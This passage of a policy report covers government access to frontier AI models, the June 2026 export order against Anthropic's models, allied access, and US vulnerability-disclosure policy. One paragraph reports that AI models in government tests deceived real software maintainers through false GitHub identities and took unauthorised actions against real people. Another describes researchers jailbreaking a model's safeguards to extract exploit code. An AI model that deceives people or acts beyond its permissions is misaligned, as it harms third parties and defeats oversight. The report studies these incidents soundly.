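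But government access also increases the risk of theft, because each agency that holds a model, or can log in to one, is another place to steal it from. The US government has lost very sensitive files before. The framework's access records and secure environments are therefore as necessary for officials as for the companies' employees.

### How Europe and Britain examine models

The European Union has powers that the American order does not grant. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the models or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI considers this difference central because the EU's powers are set out in a published law, while the American threshold is secret. Neither article requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a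 model.

Britain's AISI tests models by agreement with their developers, and it publishes many of its methods and results.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary framework under an executive order | Legal power under the AI Act | Agreement with the developer |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No compulsory wait before release | Whenever the developer agrees |
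| What the public can read | The order, but not the test, threshold or framework | The powers and procedures | Many methods and results |

RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it also regulates them. Companies may show more to testers who cannot fine them, as in Britain, but they can also stop cooperating when they expect a bad result.

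Government tests can themselves go wrong. Nolan reports that in AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and tried to deceive real software maintainers. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It responded by building tighter network controls and live monitoring. The public knows about the incident because AISI published it, but might never learn of a similar one in a classified American test.

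### Objections to the secret threshold

The most basic complaint about the NSA's test is that outsiders cannot challenge it. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, said in Breaking Defense, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The NSA can assess a model whether or not the developer takes part, and it shares its assessments only "as appropriate". The order also creates no rights companies could enforce in court.

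There are good reasons to keep the questions in such a test secret. A developer that knew them could deliberately train a model to do well or badly, and an adversary could learn which of its methods worry the NSA. But these reasons don't justify hiding the rules about who applies the test, how long a decision takes and how a company can dispute it. Semafor published a milder defence of the secrecy, which is that the government has no settled method to hide yet. If so, publishing the unfinished framework would at least let outside experts improve it.

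The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. As a practical compromise, it proposes that research centres with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already work for the government and take no money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and the government's standards institute would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The checks would add time and expense, but they would allow independent review while keeping the test secret.

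### Pressure on companies and help for incumbents

A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also not feel free to refuse a voluntary arrangement. In Nolan's article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", and Conner (2026) uses nearly the same term in *The Many Open Questions*. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. NSPM-11 adds to the pressure by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is to get the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". Declining a preview probably would not count as such conduct, but a company with large federal contracts may not want to take the risk.

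Defenders of the order can reply that companies have legal protection. In March a federal court in California temporarily blocked the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, calling it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". A large company can therefore refuse and survive, but a start-up with one government customer and no budget for a lawsuit is in a much weaker position.

Smaller companies also worry that early government approval will become a selling point. RUSI expects trusted-partner status to be commercially valuable, and Nolan found that makers of open models fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* adds that companies outside the briefings may have to decide whether to join without having read the terms. But a company outside the framework avoids a month of review and the restrictions on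 its own staff, which could help it catch up. Publishing the framework would remove the unfair part of the incumbents' advantage, which is knowing the rules before their competitors do.

### Binding rules as an alternative

Anthropic takes part in voluntary access, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made some of the strongest criticism of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests for the leading developers, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This delay would apply to use inside the company, which the June order covers least, whereas the delay in the May draft applied to release.

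Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to protect itself from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new rival cannot, and a rule that slows all leading developers may benefit the companies already in the lead.

But the charge applies at least as well to the present arrangement, in which three leading companies commented on rules that their smaller competitors have never seen. Lawmakers can limit a law to the most capable models, and rivals can read the bill and argue against it before it passes. Congress already has other proposals. In July, six House members from both parties introduced a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful developers, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI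 incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors, so neither the NSA nor the companies would choose the standard alone.

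## Drawing the line by nationality: allied access and the export order of June 2026

The executive order of 2 June left companies free to refuse the government early access to their models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. This cut off allies too, although supporters of the national security case usually speak of protecting "domestic and allied" software, which suggests that defenders at home and in allied countries should have access to the strongest models and everyone else should not. Some allies spent the rest of the summer trying to regain access.

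### The case for letting allies in

The United States has good reason to care about allied software, because attacks spread through shared networks and suppliers. But American companies could in principle use the models to find flaws and send allies only the patches. Supporters of allied access therefore have to explain why foreign defenders need to use the models themselves, and what Americans could not do for them.

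One reason to give allies access is that foreign companies own code that outsiders can't read. A Korean chipmaker is unlikely to hand its source code to an American competitor for scanning, even if American phones contain its chips. Allies also help test the models. According to Anthropic, Britain's AISI was among the testers who spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis.

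In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the US Defense Department, argues more broadly that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". He adds that allies will not choose American AI over Chinese AI if Washington can cut them off without warning.

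Allied access also carries risks, because every added user is another opportunity for theft and every added country has a government that can pressure users. Ferren's argument about numbers also extends well beyond allies. If more defenders are always better, a hospital in Brazil has as good a claim to access as one in Belgium. Favoring allies makes sense only if they are safer to trust than other countries or own more of the code that Americans depend on.

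### Who had access before the order

The eleven launch partners that Anthropic named in April were all American, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. Britain got more access than most allies. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* says it was one of the few countries that could run evaluations at first, and CPO Magazine mentions selected British organisations with early access. Europeans complained for weeks about being left behind. At one meeting, EU banks were told to drastically increase their security spending to prepare for such models.

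A representative of a Chinese think tank also asked Anthropic's staff for access at a closed-door meeting in Singapore that spring. They refused, on the spot according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises the original *New York Times* report, in which US officials said that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The meeting was unofficial and hosted by an American think tank, so the officials' belief is not proof. Refusing was an easy decision, but it did not protect anyone for long, because GLM-5.3 was free to download by the end of August.

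Many more foreign defenders were due to get access to Mythos on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations. The company declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so the public lists come from unnamed sources. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists fourteen countries, citing the *Financial Times*: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026) names NATO, the Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the members. ENISA was to be the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos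 to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

Not all of these countries are strictly allies. Switzerland is neutral, and India has no defence treaty with the United States. None of the fourteen is in eastern Europe, although the Russian group that Anthropic later exposed had mostly attacked Ukraine and other European countries. The list is probably incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries. Anthropic had chosen the organisations for their code, after talks with the US government and others, and that determined the countries, so it reached a plausible group of foreign users without having to define an ally.

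### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to let any foreign national use them anywhere. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

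Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. In it, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something its competitors may still do without one. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

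Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear had a factual basis, given what the models can do, but finds no precedent for using a rule about a few named countries to restrict all the others.

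The ban on access by foreigners inside the United States rests on the idea of a *deemed export*. If a company in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even if the designs never leave the building, because the engineer could take the knowledge home.

Using an AI model probably does not count as an export of either kind. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users get answers but never see the model's files or code. Mayer Brown notes that the department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress is considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

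The department's best reply is probably that a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers, a technique called distillation, so access to the answers might amount to a slow release of the model. But the export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why a model's answers should be treated differently. The case for the order was therefore strongest for those of Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the model's files, and much weaker for foreign customers.

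The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also raised the possibility, which *Harvard Law Review* discusses too, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This rule would be narrower and probably better, but Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models rather than particular kinds of answer.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew it a week later, which left the court with little to decide, so the legal question is probably still open.

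### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign. Asking everyone for a passport would have solved only part of the problem, because many requests reach a model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists internal tools, automated agents and sales platforms among the possible routes. If a bank's programming tool sends requests to Fable through the bank's account, one request might come from an American in Ohio, the next from a Briton in London, and a third from a program that runs overnight for both of them, but Anthropic would see only the account. So Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left older ones such as Claude Opus 4.8 on.

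The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that officials' "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". Reports about the hours before the letter support him. A source close to Anthropic said that officials first asked the company to take down Fable within 90 minutes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw it voluntarily, according to a *Politico* report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). If Swire is right, officials wanted to recall a product and used export law because it was the most readily available way to do so. The order's focus on nationality would then have been a legal formality and not a reflection of where they thought the danger lay.

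### The Amazon report and two accounts of it

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. The government learned of their report, and the export order followed.

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic's response had destroyed trust. Officials said that Amazon and five other companies testing the release had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic then brushed off the government's first calls and claimed Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic to treat this release as the first test of the new executive order.

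Sources close to Anthropic deny nearly all of this. They say that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that officials gave no details of the problem. One of them told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved it.

Outsiders cannot check who called whom, but they can assess the technical claim. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic reports that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, and it names eight, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor, already known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit until its second statement, eighteen days later. But a group of independent security leaders also argued that the same issue affects other leading models,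 according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

Officials have not published evidence that the testers unlocked everything Mythos can do. They probably did not, because Anthropic's eventual fix was a new filter trained against the one technique in Amazon's report, which would have been a poor remedy if the safeguards had failed completely.

The department's own testers at CAISI could have settled the matter, but CAISI does not seem to have published its view. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis.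 Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decision. If CAISI did supply the evaluation, it must have considered the model dangerous despite excellent safeguards. This is possible, but it makes a total ban harder to justify.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked for the evidence in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and whether it had followed the review and public notice process in the 2018 act. Kessler told the committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that an "is informed" letter doesn't require their review.

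### Partial clearance and withdrawal

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organisations on a list attached to his letter, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all American. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

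The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. So for four more days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could legally use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, whose safeguards the company was repairing.

For Mythos 5, access now depended on a person's employer more than on nationality.

| User | After the letter of 12 June | After the letter of 26 June (Mythos 5 only) |
|---|---|---|
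| US citizen at a listed American company | Legal, but switched off | Has access |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa at the same company | Banned | Has access |
| US citizen at an unlisted water utility | Legal, but switched off | Legal, but not supplied |
| British citizen at a British bank | Banned | Banned |
| ENISA | Banned | Banned |

Giving access to employers is sensible because they can vet their staff, keep records and face penalties for misuse. The same is true of a well-run British bank, but the department left out every foreign organisation.

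Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. He referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but Fox Business could not establish which changes had persuaded him (*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

The company also made four commitments:

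- It will give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and lend staff to help test them.
- It will quickly report serious bypasses and misuse, and join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

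The executive order had invited companies to offer much of this freely, but it looks less voluntary after an eighteen-day shutdown. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI agreed on 26 June, without needing a letter, to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners approved by the government.

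The dispute may yet produce a useful scale for the severity of *jailbreaks*, methods of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic is working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. If there had been an agreed scale in June, officials would at least have had to say which score they disputed. Independent testers should assign the scores, because a company has an incentive to rate its own failures as minor.

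### What the order denied adversaries

If Anthropic is right about the report, the order denied adversaries almost nothing, because they could get the skills Amazon had demonstrated by downloading the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

If the officials are right, the order kept Mythos-level hacking skill from adversaries for eighteen days, between a twelfth and a seventh of the 4-to-7-month lag. The order did not lengthen the lag by a full eighteen days, because Chinese developers could continue their own research in the meantime.

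The shutdown did interrupt two other routes. Developers who train their models on Fable's answers could not collect any for those eighteen days. The White House later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 this way, which suggests that the interruption had some value, although Fable already had a filter against copying. Ferren reports that unauthorised access to restricted models also worried the White House. Switching off Mythos 5 for everyone stopped thieves too, who would never apply for a licence. A rule that actually separated users by nationality would not have stopped them, because they use other people's accounts.

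Restricting the models does not seem to have made Chinese companies less ambitious. DeepSeek had never raised outside money before June, when it completed a $7.4 billion round. People familiar with its founder's thinking told Yang, Liu and Osawa of the news site The Information that the April announcement of Mythos had changed his mind. His decision suggests that Chinese developers respond to a closed American model by building their own, though the export order can't have caused it, because the order came later.

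### What it cost defenders

Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, titled *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*. *Cybersecurity vets protest ‘dangerous’ US government ban on Anthropic’s most powerful models* (2026) reported 76 signatures, including that of Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The signers complained that the order had "taken the best models away" from defenders, and that doing this "without a good reason when our adversaries are rapidly advancing is dangerous".

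Reuters found security leaders from Nvidia and Adobe among the signers, who numbered nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Many signers buy or sell such tools, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome, but they are also among the people best placed to know what defenders had lost.

The immediate loss was probably smaller than the letter implied. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and defenders could still use Opus 4.8. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early partners, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview throughout. People already had a long queue of findings in open-source software to check, so an eighteen-day pause in the search can't have delayed many patches.

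Newcomers lost more, and many of them were foreign. ENISA lost its access days after Anthropic offered it. American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the US government when the order ended.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic promised it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The export order was in force for only eighteen of those roughly hundred days, so it explains only part of the delay. Talks between Brussels and Anthropic had begun in the spring and lasted five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The agency also began testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it was one version behind on Mythos because Anthropic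 had not given it access to version 5.1, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported.

The order also did lasting harm to defenders everywhere. The government's concern about one jailbreak led directly to a new Anthropic filter that flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, and passes them to a weaker model. Stamos had warned of a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". A company that has lost its main product for eighteen days because the model found some minor flaws has a strong incentive to make the next model refuse more.

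Since Anthropic opened applications for Mythos in October, many allied defenders no longer need to be on a short list to get access. Nationality may still matter in the least restricted tier, where the US government helps review applicants, but they cannot read those decisions.

### Allies look for other suppliers

At the G7 summit in France in June, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney reportedly warned other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Governments there also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for allied access, without a firm result. NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July, and an official expected their closing statement to mention AI and cyber issues only briefly. Former NATO official Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. US Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend the Ankara summit partly to reassure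 allies that Washington would not "alienate" them over access.

European governments and companies are also trying to depend less on Washington. RUSI describes an EU package that includes support for open-source AI and a proposed law to expand computing capacity. In Britain, a group that includes the arms makers BAE Systems and Babcock plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The French AI company Mistral has formed a defence alliance with Helsing, a German maker of military AI. Projects this large take a long time to prepare, so the export order is unlikely to have started them, but it made them more urgent.

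A sovereign model protects a country from being cut off, but it helps defenders only if it is good enough. To compete on capability alone, a British model would have to match the best Chinese open-weight models, which are free to download. Many defenders may also find a Chinese model more dependable than an American one, since nobody can switch off a copy that runs on their own computers.

RUSI sees this appeal growing outside Europe. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. If the export order pushed allied defenders toward these models, it worked against the US aim of spreading American AI.

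Swire compares the order to American export controls of the early 1990s, which treated encryption products as munitions. Companies could sell some products only at home until the Clinton administration loosened many of the rules later in the decade. The problem is harder for AI companies, because they supply a service from their own computers and can lose every foreign customer within hours.

Allies could get some protection from contracts without building anything. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it will go to court if any government orders it to suspend their services. AI companies could make the same promise and agree to a notice period before withdrawing a model. Neither commitment would override an American order.

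### India

Organisations in India were reportedly among Anthropic's partners in June, although India buys Russian weapons and has avoided formal alliances for decades. A rule that limited access to treaty allies would exclude India. That would also hurt American companies, which hire Indian firms to write and maintain much of their software. One of these firms, Tata Consultancy Services, is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and building products with it for banks, hospitals and public bodies.

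Suppose an Indian team maintains the payment system of a bank in Ohio. The system is domestic software because it belongs to an American bank and serves American customers. Under the June order, the team could not have used Fable to look for flaws in it. The bank would have had to find other engineers or use a weaker model.

This does not mean every Indian organisation should qualify. India's intelligence services have their own interests and might press a local company for access. It would make more sense to approve the team to work on the bank's code through monitored accounts, and to treat a request from an Indian spy agency like one from any other foreign government.

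### A Chinese-born engineer in California

A security company in California might employ four engineers born in Shanghai: an American citizen, a U.S. permanent resident, a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and a Canadian citizen. The June order would have let the first two use Fable and banned the other two, because export rules don't treat U.S. citizens and permanent residents as foreign nationals.

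Ordinary export rules would at least distinguish between the last two, because they assign a deemed export to a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The fourth engineer therefore counts as Canadian. The June order, however, required a licence for both Canada and China.

Chinese intelligence might threaten the parents of any of the four, whatever passport their child holds. It might also bribe a colleague born in Kansas, who would pass a nationality check. Citizenship matters somewhat, because Chinese law obliges citizens to help the state's intelligence work, and someone who hopes to return has more to lose by refusing. But it is weak evidence about any one person. Background checks, company-controlled devices and records of what each user does would catch more than a nationality check, and employers can apply them to everyone.

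A nationality rule also takes skilled people away from defence. Anthropic's foreign employees helped build these models, and presumably some of them work on the safeguards. The order banned them from using Fable just when the government wanted those safeguards repaired.

### Countries outside any alliance

A hospital in Malawi may run the same version of Windows as one in Manchester, but Malawi has no defence treaty with the United States or Britain. None of the fourteen countries reported in June is in Africa or Latin America. In its July comment, Chatham House predicted that a scheme limited to trusted partners would deepen fears of a security gap between countries with and without access.

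Poor countries are already building their own models, such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and UlizaLlama in Africa, but these serve local languages and needs and are unlikely to match Mythos at finding flaws. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that open models suit such countries better because they are cheaper and easier to adapt. The strongest open models are Chinese. If the Malawian hospital wants an AI model to check its systems, a Chinese one may be the only good choice it can afford.

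Rich countries have selfish reasons to care about this hospital. Volt Typhoon could use a hijacked router in Malawi to relay an attack on Guam, and another NotPetya could start wherever a large Western company has a poorly protected branch. The argument for protecting allied software therefore also applies to a lot of software in countries that are not allies.

Richer governments could protect a hospital in Malawi without handing over a powerful model. They could pay for technicians to install updates, or have a trusted organisation scan the hospital's systems on request and send back only the repairs. Anthropic has said that it wants to expand Glasswing's geographical reach much further, but a scanning service could reach Malawi sooner. The service's operators would need to know who runs the hospital's computers, but they would not need to consider the country's alliances.

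## Fixing flaws or keeping them for attack

States that call for safer software also break into foreign computers, often through the kinds of flaws they want fixed. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the patch protects both a hospital in Ohio and a ministry in Beijing. If the NSA has been using that flaw to read the ministry's files, it loses that access. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) explains that the agency can either tell the maker and get the flaw fixed, or keep it secret and use it for eavesdropping. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, the hospital stays exposed to anyone else who finds it.

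### How the US government decides

The *vulnerabilities equities process* is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw it has found or keep it for its own use. ("Equities" are the interests an agency has at stake.) Officials wrote the rules in 2010 but kept the existence of the process secret until 2014, when Bloomberg reported that the NSA had been exploiting Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, for at least two years. The intelligence agencies denied the report and revealed the process to support their denial. Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the agencies did not follow the process between 2010 and 2013, when only the NSA was reviewing flaws. The rules became public in 2016, in response to a lawsuit.

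The current U.S. rules are in *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). The review board includes agencies that use flaws, such as the CIA, the NSA and the Justice Department, and departments concerned with civilian systems, such as Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce. No member represents software makers or the public. The NSA also serves as the board's secretariat.

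An agency that finds a zero-day sends the secretariat a description and a recommendation. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies, which have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they can't agree, they vote. If they vote to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the software's maker. If they vote to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews the decision every year, and sooner if it learns that criminals or another state are using the flaw. The board can also limit how agencies use a flaw, or warn only selected organisations.

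In deciding whether a flaw should be fixed, members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether owners would install a patch. They also consider what information spies could get by using the flaw, whether they could get it some other way, and how the decision would affect relations with companies and allies. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

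There is no formula for deciding whether to fix a flaw or keep it. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that even the maker often can't tell how many medical devices or bank machines contain a piece of its code. Agencies also need not submit flaws to the process if they bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or received them from a foreign government on similar terms. Only the duty to report to Congress is set by law, so a president can change the rest of the process.

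### What is public about the results

Officials have long claimed that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the first actual numbers. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, including 29 it first reviewed that year and ten it had kept in earlier years.

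The page does not give the number of flaws the government kept. If the 90% rate applied to first-time reviews, 29 disclosures would mean the government kept about three newly reviewed flaws that year. Exploits in RAND's study lasted 6.9 years on average, so keeping three a year would build a stock of about twenty. This is a guess based on an old percentage, and it leaves out every exempt flaw. The number also measures danger poorly, since one flaw in Windows can matter more than fifty in obscure products.

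The government does not know how many of the 39 flaws the makers patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. It therefore cannot say how much safety it gained by giving up 39 possible ways into foreign systems. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber policy chief, complains in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that companies sometimes fail to act on the flaws officials report to them.

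### EternalBlue

The NSA exploit EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. When another computer sent a list of file attributes, Windows read the list's declared length, dropped any invalid entries and corrected the length to match. But it rewrote only the lower half of the number. If an attacker declared a length of 65,536 bytes and only the first 65,373 were valid, Windows recorded 130,909 instead of 65,373. It then copied far more data than the memory it had set aside could hold, and the excess overwrote memory in the core of the system. An attacker who prepared that memory carefully could take over the machine without a password.

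The *Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that officials had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. One former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish stolen NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

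On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to copy itself onto more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. A researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack. NotPetya used the same exploit in June. *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026) puts the damage from the two attacks at $10 billion. When the White House published its charter that November, The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to growing concern about the loss of such tools.

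In the NSA's defence, the patch was available 59 days before WannaCry, so the attack used a flaw that was already public. An earlier warning would also have let criminals study the patch sooner. But five more years of updates and new computers would have left far fewer machines exposed by 2017.

The board must consider the chance that a secret flaw will be captured, leaked or sold, as well as the chance that someone else will find it independently. Symantec found that a Chinese group had been using variants of the NSA's tools since March 2016, a year before the leak, and suggested that the group may have captured them from an NSA attack. In 2025, a manager at an American defence contractor pleaded guilty to selling eight exploit components to a broker that says it supplies the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*).

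### The agencies and Glasswing

Within days of Anthropic's April announcement, American officials and contractors were discussing what it meant for their own hacking. A person familiar with several intelligence agencies said the agencies wanted secure code but also wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command, saw "huge potential" for offence but expected "a real equity conversation". She said that if the United States exploits a flaw in an adversary's network, it has to be able to defend its own infrastructure against the same flaw.

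By June the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for offensive operations, with about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* says only that the agency could use the model against networks in countries including China and Iran. Both articles rely on unnamed sources, and neither identifies a target.

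Under the June executive order, the NSA may also test new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The charter covers any new flaw the government learns of, so it should apply to any zero-day the NSA finds in these tests. But it is unclear whether officials submit what they find.

The NSA is worth involving because it knows better than any civilian body what a skilled attacker can do with a model, and because it discloses some serious flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a Windows flaw that let attackers forge the certificates used to verify software. But an agency that uses flaws should not be the only one to know the test results. A civilian tester such as CAISI could receive every finding at the same time as the NSA and submit it to the board.

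### A board built for dozens of flaws

Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by early November, about 130 times as many as the government disclosed in 2023. That is an average of more than 20 a day since April. If the NSA found flaws at a similar rate, several agencies could not spend five days debating each one.

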